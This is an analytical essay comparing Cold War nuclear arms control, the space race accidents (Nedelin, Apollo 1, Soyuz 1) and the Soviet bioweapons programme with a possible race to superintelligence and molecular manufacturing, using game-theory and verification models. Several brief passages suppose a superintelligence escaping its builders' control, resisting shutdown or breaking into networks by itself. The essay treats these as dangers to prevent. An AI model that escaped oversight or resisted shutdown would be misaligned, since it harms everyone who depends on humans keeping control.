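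In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their forces. One treaty allowed each side at most 200 interceptors to shoot down missiles, because a country would build more missiles if it feared the other side could stop them. A temporary agreement froze the number of missile launchers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's spy satellites, which could count launchers from orbit. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit the number of warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

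Ideas as well as satellites contributed to arms control. Belfield points out that scholars at Harvard and MIT worked out much of the theory around 1960, and that several of them later joined the government. Ferguson gives a more discouraging explanation for the long delay. He says the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should negotiate over AI now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, but Soviet leaders were in the same position in 1946 and chose to catch up.

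Later treaties went further and, along with the end of the Cold War, helped cut the number of warheads in the world from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,300. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. China, which is rapidly expanding its arsenal, was never a party.

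All these limits came after both sides had the weapons. The nuclear powers never agreed to give up a new type of bomb before someone had built it, although Fermi and Rabi had described a way to try. That is a poor precedent for superintelligence if, as some fear, the first superintelligent system could be impossible to control.

### How far the comparison holds

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Ord notes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, and that the shortage seriously constrained the Soviets. But lower-grade ore is common, so this control could not last. Separating the right kind of uranium took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. After the war, small teams used fairly minor improvements to build working centrifuges, which were about 50 times as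 efficient as other methods.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and a government can restrict their sale. But better methods could let developers do more with fewer chips, much as centrifuges made enrichment cheaper. The comparison fails for molecular manufacturing because its raw materials would be common elements.

Nuclear tests are also very hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days, and the 1963 treaty depended on such detection. Training an AI system produces no comparable signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what AI systems its computers are training. Even a very large project can stay secret. By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project's uranium plants were using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity, and the project employed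 about 485,000 people in all, yet Popp and colleagues report that German intelligence apparently had no idea it existed. Spy satellites would make a project of that size much harder to hide today, but they would be of little use for finding a nanofactory that fits on a desk.

Governments owned the nuclear bombs, the materials and most of the knowledge, so no company lost its customers when testing stopped in 1958. Private companies own the leading AI systems, and millions of businesses use them, so a halt would cost more and have more opponents. Ferguson observes that the world still has far more nuclear warheads than power reactors, of which there are 436. Civilian use of AI has come first. Governments can regulate their own companies by law, a power they lack over foreign armies, but they must be willing to use it. Molecular manufacturing could follow either pattern, because a state might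 build the first factory in secret and businesses would then want copies.

The greatest difference is that a bomb has no goals, cannot copy itself and will not resist when its owners take it apart, although it can go off by accident, as the one at Goldsboro nearly did. Nuclear deterrence works, to the extent that it does, because the people who decide whether to use the weapons fear retaliation. If a superintelligence escaped its builder's control, there might be no country to retaliate against. York could argue that coming second was safe because the United States had only to fear what Soviet leaders would do with their bomb, but with superintelligence every country might also have to fear what the machine would do.

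In this respect, molecular manufacturing is more like nuclear weapons. Its main danger would be a war between the owners of nanofactories. Deterrence and treaties are meant to prevent that kind of disaster, but both would be harder to maintain than with nuclear weapons.

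## The space race

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy set the United States the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The programme, Apollo, at one time employed 400,000 Americans, according to NASA. American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* explains that its main purpose was to win back prestige the country had lost to Soviet successes.

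The space race is a good test of the claim that rushing reduces safety, because both sides worked to well-known deadlines and investigators later examined the worst accidents in detail.

### The launch-pad explosion of October 1960

The deadliest accident involved the R-16 missile, so it belongs partly to the nuclear race, but it happened at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union also launched its cosmonauts. The missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, and the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted a successful first test before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Yangel sent the missile to the launch site with many technical problems unsolved.

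Technicians fuelled the missile on 23 October and found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which managers judged acceptable. Then a fault in the control panel burst the wrong set of seals between the tanks and the engines, after which the missile could stand fuelled for no more than two days. The launch team had no procedure for draining it, and even if drained, it would have been too corroded by the propellant for another attempt. The head of the launch site later said that his team had proposed draining it anyway and that his superiors refused. In some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to do that in a nuclear war.

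The next day Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin, apparently about when the missile would fly. He went to the pad and sat within 20 metres of the missile. About 250 people were nearby, although the safety rules required most of them to leave before fuelling. Technicians were running several tests at once to save time. One of them reset a switch after the missile's batteries were on, which started the second-stage engine, and its flame burned through the full tank below. RussianSpaceWeb puts the death toll at 92, including Nedelin, while The Space Review gives estimates of 60 to 150. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with colleagues, one of whom hoped to talk him into another delay.

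A commission of inquiry blamed a design flaw in the control system and managers who were too confident in the missile. It recommended more tests, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures, but also wanted test launches to resume the following month. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the explosion until 1989.

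### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in Florida for a launch due in February. They sat in a sealed capsule filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. A fire started, probably from an electrical spark, and toxic gases killed all three. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Opening it took at least 90 seconds even in good conditions, and rescuers needed about five minutes.

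Because the rocket contained no fuel, NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, and no fire or medical team was standing by. Yet according to Benson and Faherty's *Moonport* (1978), the researcher Emmanuel Roth had told NASA in 1964 that even supposedly flame-proof materials would burn in oxygen. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the capsule, wrote the same year that the fire danger was especially great on the launch pad. Fires had also broken out in several oxygen test chambers. The capsule still contained about 32 kilograms of nylon netting, foam and Velcro, according to the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

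The capsule was also badly made. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists poor wiring, leaking coolant and 113 significant engineering changes still unfinished when the company delivered the capsule. According to Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*, Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, told reporters a month before the fire that he hoped "to God there is no safety involved in the things that slip through". Apollo's director, General Samuel Phillips, had sent the company a harsh review in December 1965, but he complained mainly that its work was late.

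The deadline's role in the fire is less clear. In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences concluded that years of safe flights and tests with pure oxygen had made NASA complacent. It did not find that the 1969 target had caused the fire. Designers had rejected a quick-opening hatch because they feared it might open in space. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test instructions the evening before the fire, but the review board found that these did not contribute to the accident.

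The best evidence of schedule pressure comes from NASA's head, James Webb, who told the senators that the redesigned capsule included improvements NASA already knew about but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing as much flammable material as possible, which would have left the fire much less to burn. The deadline had made this precaution harder to take, and NASA's managers had underestimated how much they needed it, though they had not knowingly accepted a deadly risk to save time.

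### Soyuz 1

In March 1967, General Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that the Apollo astronauts had died because of unnecessary haste and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. Six weeks later, Vladimir Komarov took off in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft and died when it crashed.

No cosmonaut had flown for two years, and in that time NASA had flown ten crewed missions. Soviet leaders wanted a spectacle around May Day in the fiftieth year after the revolution. Two spacecraft would dock in orbit, and two cosmonauts would cross from one to the other in spacesuits. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, which draws on flight transcripts and participants' diaries, describes the three uncrewed tests that came before:

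- In November 1966, the spacecraft failed to point the right way for re-entry and never landed.
- In December, an explosion after an aborted launch destroyed the launch pad.
- In February 1967, the spacecraft came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank to the bottom of a lake.

Most of the engineers still voted to put people on the next flight. Ivan Prudnikov, a senior designer, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing. General Aleksandr Mrykin, who had invited Yangel for that cigarette in 1960, and a deputy head of the launch site also objected, but the majority overruled them. Nine days before the launch, specialists reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft. Kamanin wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the flight but did not have a strong enough reason to oppose it.

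In orbit, one of Komarov's solar panels failed to open and a sensor he needed for steering fogged up. Controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him home. His main parachute then jammed in its container, the reserve tangled, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

The official investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute container out of shape. Some engineers believed a factory mistake had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Either way, the second spacecraft had the same fault, and its crew of three would almost certainly have died too. Engineers made the container larger, conical and smooth, and added a separate system for releasing a jammed parachute. The government dismissed the chief parachute designer.

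Nobody had knowingly ignored the parachute fault that killed Komarov. The Space Review notes that even the people who objected to the flight never considered the parachute. The three earlier uncrewed spacecraft had not revealed the fault: one never left the ground, one was lost before it could land, and a hole in the third let the pressure equalise, so its parachute container kept its shape. Another uncrewed flight might well have exposed the problem, but in the rush to launch, that test was skipped.

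A more dramatic version of the story is popular but probably false. In the book *Starman*, Komarov knows that he will die, flies anyway to save his friend and backup Yuri Gagarin, and curses his superiors on the way down. *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (Wolchover, 2011) reports that historians objected that these claims came from a single former KGB officer whose account nobody had verified. In the transcripts, Komarov is calm. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, nobody could have heard him as he fell, because the radio antenna was in the lines of the parachute that failed to open.

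In another story, Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party's overseer of the space programme, threatened to strip Komarov of his decorations unless he flew. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* says this is hard to corroborate, and cites notes by the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, in which Komarov himself presses for crewed flights as soon as possible. There is better evidence that politicians pressed the designers. Mishin complained in a 1990 interview that he had never been able to work without someone above him shouting at him to hurry. He also denied that deadlines had caused any errors, though as the man in charge he had an obvious reason to deny it.

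### Slowing down in the middle of a race

After the fire, NASA stopped all crewed flights and redesigned the capsule. The new hatch opened in three seconds, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, and engineers strictly limited flammable materials. NASA replaced the managers responsible for the spacecraft and set up a safety office independent of the Apollo programme. The cabin now held a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad, but NASA kept pure oxygen for the flight. Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?* attributes this to the need to reach the Moon, although the senators noted that mixed gases had their own dangers.

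The next crew flew in October 1968, twenty months after Apollo 1 had been due to launch. NASA had at first expected a delay of about a year. The Senate committee did not criticise the delay and wanted safety to come first "even at the expense of target dates". Two of its members added that landing on the Moon in the 1970s instead would not be a disaster. By May 1967, the estimated cost of the whole programme had risen by only about 2 per cent.

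NASA's pause after the Apollo fire shows that a competitor can slow down while still trying to win. The pause was easier to accept because the failure was public and NASA itself would have suffered most from another one. It also set the program back less than it might seem, because engineers used the time to test the Moon rocket without a crew. The Soviet Union lost almost as much time, since it flew no cosmonauts for 18 months after Komarov's death. That was lucky for NASA, because the Soviets had not slowed down after the Apollo fire. Without the Soyuz disaster, the pause would have tested American patience more.

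NASA's caution also had limits. In December 1968 it sent three astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of its largest rocket, which had malfunctioned badly on its previous flight. The lunar lander was late, and American intelligence had warned that cosmonauts might soon make the same trip.

Dangerous haste can also occur without a rival. In January 1986, long after the race had ended, NASA was under pressure to fly the space shuttle more often than it safely could. It launched *Challenger* in freezing weather over the objections of engineers, and seven people died.

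### How the contest cooled

Kennedy had tried to turn the race into a joint project almost as soon as he started it. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, he proposed that the two countries go to the Moon together. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", then said that disarmament must come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

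Kennedy repeated the offer at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, asking why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". A month later, Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union had no plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon and wished the Americans success. The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963) mentions a claim that his statement was a ploy to slow the Americans down. Kennedy said that the United States would go ahead whatever the Soviets did.

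Khrushchev was apparently telling the truth. Seattle Astronomy (2015) reported a talk in which the historian John Logsdon said that the Soviet Union had no lunar programme in September 1963 and that the United States "was racing only itself". This resembles the missile gap, except that the Soviets did decide in 1964 to attempt a landing. After they lost, they claimed until 1989 that they had never taken part. Because their true denial in 1963 sounded much like their later false ones, governments have reason to want evidence of a rival's plans that does not depend on the rival's word.

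According to Logsdon, Khrushchev was at first interested in a joint flight, but his advisers feared it would reveal how far behind the Soviets were. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had changed his mind in November 1963 and decided to accept, according to TerraDaily. Kennedy died that month, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. The United States might therefore not have taken part even if Khrushchev had agreed.

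The two governments had more success in limiting what the winner could gain. In the same UN speech, Kennedy agreed to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons aboard spacecraft, as Smith (1963) reported in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. This led to the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967, the day of the Apollo fire. Its parties may not put nuclear weapons in orbit, build military bases on the Moon or claim any part of it as territory. The treaty did not slow the race, but it meant the loser did not have to fear that the winner would claim the Moon. It also left gaps. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that travelled part of the way around the Earth in orbit, and American officials accepted that this did not violate the treaty.

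The United States landed two men on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test launches, and the Soviets turned to space stations. In July 1975, an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz docked in orbit, and their crews shook hands. The joint mission required the openness that Khrushchev's advisers had feared, but by then the race was over.

### What carries over to AI and molecular manufacturing

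The Soviet Union lost pride and money in the race to the Moon, but it remained as safe from attack as before. This counts as low enmity in the 2013 racing model, which would predict a good deal of caution. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence or nanofactories to disarm it would be under much more pressure to cut corners on safety.

It would also risk more by pausing for a long time. NASA's pause lasted twenty months, longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead over Chinese AI models, so if the Americans alone paused for that long, they would probably lose their whole lead. With self-copying factories, even a pause of a few days might matter.

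The space accidents killed crews and ground staff, but left investigators with wreckage, witnesses and time for an inquiry. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be no chance to redesign it. AI developers have smaller failures to learn from, such as the cybersecurity tests of July 2026, and these can prompt redesigns, as the Apollo fire did, if the same weaknesses appear in weaker systems first. Molecular manufacturing offers less opportunity to learn from smaller failures because its main danger is war.

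A catastrophe that threatened everyone might make leaders more careful than they were with other people's lives in 1967, but only if they recognised the danger. In all three disasters those in charge underestimated the risk, including Nedelin, who was sitting beside the missile. People can make that mistake whatever the size of the prize, so it is likely to recur with AI, where developers may also take a run of successes with weaker systems as proof that their methods are safe.

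Secrecy could make such mistakes more common. In March 1961, trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union hid the accident until the 1980s. NASA might have treated its own capsule differently if it had known, though it had already failed to act on several oxygen fires in the United States.

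## Why no state can easily stop

The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon and remained as safe as before. A government that gave up on superintelligence or molecular manufacturing while a rival carried on might become less safe, so stopping would be difficult even if every government wanted to.

### The security dilemma

Governments have no higher authority to protect them, so each tries to become strong enough to protect itself. This frightens its neighbours, who do the same, and all of them end up less safe. The political scientist John Herz called this the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). It can start an arms race even if no state wants to conquer another.

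Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began building one too, the British foreign secretary complained that a stronger German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but adds that the British often forgot that their own fleet could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade at any time.

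AI creates the same difficulty. A system that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks can find them in a rival's too. American limits on chip exports, which may seem defensive in Washington, can look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China weak permanently.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is mildest when a state can survive being cheated, because it can then wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack provide this safety, and so does any technology that makes defending easier than attacking. Governments will therefore find it easier to hold back if they agree with Fearon that superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power.

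### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Jervis compares two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the "stag hunt", which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In the stag hunt, which comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a rabbit, but then the others get nothing. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, so each will stay if he is sure that the others will.

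The table ranks the results of both games from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with State A's result first.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Both stop** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Only State A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Only State B races** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Both race** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The games differ only in whether a state whose rival has stopped would rather race or stop too.

Writers disagree about which game-theory model describes AI competition, partly because they have different contests in mind. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) treats military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Babic and Wong (2026)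 think AI competition as a whole is closer to a stag hunt, because both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding dangerous mistakes.

Whether the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to hold back if the other does, depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows this with a simple model. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm from a disaster, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither state builds superintelligence, both get 0. A state that builds it alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. If *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*), this is less than 0 and the race is a stag hunt. That threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

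The essay concludes that an agreement is then feasible in theory, but two states in a stag hunt may still need a great deal of trust. Suppose that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that each state has an even chance of winning if both race. If the risk of disaster is 11 per cent, a state does better by stopping only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its rival will stop. If the risk is 20 per cent, it needs to be only 44 per cent sure, but that 44 per cent rises to 62 if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. Fear of losing can therefore make a state too suspicious to stop, although it cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

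Officials may also fail to consider stopping. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### Promises about the future

A government may sincerely agree to stop and then change its mind, or lose power to people who never wanted the agreement. Jervis writes that leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In a 1995 article, Fearon used it to explain why two countries sometimes fight even though both would prefer a settlement. One expects the other to grow stronger and then break its word.

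In 2015, for example, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. A new US president withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

The problem is worst when a state could gain a decisive lead before others had time to respond, which arms control specialists call "breakout". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who thought this made an AI treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, which gives its rivals time to build their own. Superintelligence might not give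 rivals that time, because building the weapon could be the same act as using it.

How easily a country can break out of a treaty depends partly on how close the parties were to the technology when they stopped. Negotiators tried to keep Iran about a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to react. Likewise, two countries that stopped three years short of superintelligence would have much less to fear from each other than two that stopped a month short. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest against a treaty signed late in the race. With molecular manufacturing, countries would probably have to stop before anyone built a factory that could copy itself, since capacity that doubled every day would grow a thousandfold in ten days.

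Changes of government can make arms control easier as well as harder. According to a New Books Network summary, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies.

### Checking without exposing secrets

Fear of cheating is only part of why arms control agreements are so rare, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments refuse because inspectors would learn too much else. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns to win a war. Sometimes no level of openness meets both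 conditions.

Coe and Vaynman use a model in which one state might arm secretly while another watches. If the small discount for future gains is left out, cheating does not pay when

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

- λ is the chance each month that a secret programme will succeed.
- τ is the chance each month that the other side will detect an unfinished programme.
- *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides together, all of which could go to rewarding the state that might cheat.
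- *G* is what that state would gain by succeeding instead of being caught.
- *k* is the monthly cost of the programme.

Suppose *S* is 5, *G* is 30 and *k* is 0.1. If a secret programme has a 2 per cent chance of success each month, an 8 per cent monthly chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the monthly chance of success is 10 per cent, the monthly chance of detection must be at least 53 per cent to deter it. Deterring programmes that are likely to succeed sooner therefore requires much closer inspection, which exposes more secrets.

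A state that stops its weapons programmes can still be attacked if others believe it hasn't. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to look at that service, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam also had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

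Governments have reached arms agreements when they could check compliance without inspectors. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. They could not agree on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because it did not want other countries to find out that its stocks of war material had run low.

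Better inspection methods can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections of its own sites. For the 1987 treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, it proposed placing inspectors at only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. But the treaty removed weapons that both sides already knew how to build. A year before the treaty, the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, found that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to build.

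### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful purpose. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and signed it, then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop vaccines and medicines for civilians. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The cover was convincing because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same microbes and fermentation tanks.

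The programme kept going partly because Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Some biologists also had a professional interest in it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent member of the Academy of Sciences, told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. The military money that followed helped to revive Soviet genetics, which Stalin had nearly destroyed.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States was suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. American scientists could not investigate until 1992, when they found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

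Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in 1991 and met with evasion. Later that year Soviet experts toured American sites. One of them, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he saw that there was none. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to end. But later mutual visits broke down, and Russia never let the visitors into its main military laboratories.

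In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues more broadly that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The biological case only partly supports this. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating during the 1980s, but it had no conclusive proof, and leaving the treaty would have gained it only the right to build weapons it did not want.

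The Soviet Union hid the extent of its programme for about 17 years but gained no decisive advantage, because American nuclear weapons still deterred it. A country that hid a superintelligence project for even one year might gain much more.

### Four technologies compared

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and industries use them. Wide use matters because inspecting a widespread technology exposes more secrets. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are few and separate from most other work, so governments can tolerate close inspection. Military and civilian uses of modern biotechnology are also hard to tell apart, and the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and expect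 AI to fall into it.

In the table, the last row describes designs that exist only on paper.

| | Scarce inputs | Visibility | Civilian use | Speed of breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large plants, and tests that other countries can detect | Power and medicine, mostly at separate sites | Months to years |
| **Biological weapons** | Few, since most of the microbes occur in nature | Very low, because a small laboratory can look civilian | Medicine, food and farming | Weeks to months |
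| **AI** | Advanced chips, large amounts of electricity, skilled researchers | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | Almost every industry | Unknown, but perhaps months or less once AI does the research |
| **Molecular manufacturing** | Almost none after the first factory | Very low, because a factory could fit on a desk | Potentially most manufacturing | Days to weeks, if factories copy themselves daily |

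Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about one limited to superintelligence. They think outsiders could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian work, and that no economy will depend on superintelligence until someone builds it. Countries could also keep military secrets from inspectors by training such systems in separate buildings from those that run military AI.

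A treaty against superintelligence would probably have to limit some civilian AI too, even though no industry would have to give up a superintelligence it was already using. The companies closest to superintelligence are building it by improving products they already sell, and a training run for the next commercial model may look much like one for something far more dangerous. The need for scarce chips is a better reason to think a treaty could work, because it gives inspectors somewhere to start, which they lack with biological weapons.

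Molecular manufacturing looks even harder to monitor. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed inspecting military nanotechnology at any time and in any place. The United States could not accept such inspections for missiles, and inspectors would have many more places to search with nanofactories.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how countries use technologies in the dead zone instead of whether they own them. They admit that other countries could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable with drones, but not with a superintelligence that nobody could shut down.

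### Disagreement about the danger

A stag hunt can fail because one player doesn't think cooperating is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. State A thinks the risk is 30 per cent and would stop if its rival did. State B thinks the risk is 5 per cent, so it races whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because that is better for it than letting B win. Both states end up racing because one is less worried, as Shulman and Armstrong feared.

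Such disagreements are common. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Governments disagree too. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI that China signed.

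Public evidence can narrow the gap, as it did after Castle Bravo, and a serious accident with AI might have a similar effect. But evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. A system that broke into hundreds of protected networks by itself would frighten some officials and make others want one. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to race towards it, but also no reason to stop its companies from building it.

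Only a few countries can currently build the most advanced AI, so an agreement would not need every country to join at once. As the technology gets cheaper, more countries would have to be included.

### People who gain from the race

A race can hurt a country as a whole but benefit some of the people in it. Jervis observed that governments find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex wants more weapons for its own sake. The US Air Force's inflated forecasts of Soviet missiles are one example. According to Altmann's figures, the armed forces were receiving about 30 per cent of the US government's main nanotechnology budget by 2008. Little of this money was related to nanofactories, but it gave military agencies a stake in the field.

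Companies gain from the race when they use it to argue against regulation. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, says their main argument is the danger of losing ground to China. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the result is a "Regulation Sacrifice" in which every major country praises responsible AI but weakens or postpones rules at home and negotiates half-heartedly abroad. In the games reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players representing governments tended to focus on beating China, while those representing AI companies focused on speed. Games are weak evidence of how real officials behave, but this pattern would leave nobody responsible for the shared danger.

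A determined leader can overrule these interests. In the 1980s the Soviet armed forces resisted foreign inspectors, citing national security. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to think the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country, so the leadership accepted them.

Not all commercial interests favour rivalry between states. Nvidia, for example, would like to sell more chips to China, which would shorten the American lead. Politicians may also find that voters want a slower pace. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. But a company with billions of dollars at stake will usually lobby harder than a mildly worried voter.

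### The case for winning

Some people want their own side to race because they think the world will be safer if it wins. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that campaigns for restraint in democracies could restrain only democracies. He wanted democracies to develop assemblers first and use the lead to build defences. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent dangerous AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

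Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also thought that giving up molecular manufacturing was "impractical and probably impossible". China, Europe and Japan all had nanotechnology programmes, and related technologies were making the work easier every year. Giving it up would also lose or at least delay a chance to end most poverty and hunger. But Treder thought leaving the technology uncontrolled was just as dangerous. His argument supports developing it under careful management, which need not involve a race between nations.

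Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead in AI and then use part of it to work on safety. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps secure an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the US position when the Soviet Union collapsed. Shulman and Armstrong had earlier suggested that a country with a decisive lead could use its AI to enforce safety rules on everyone else, and then proceed slowly.

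If somebody is certain to build superintelligence, it matters a great deal who does, because a careful government that answers to voters and courts may well use it better than a dictatorship would. People who want to stop the race also have to explain what happens if the other side refuses to stop.

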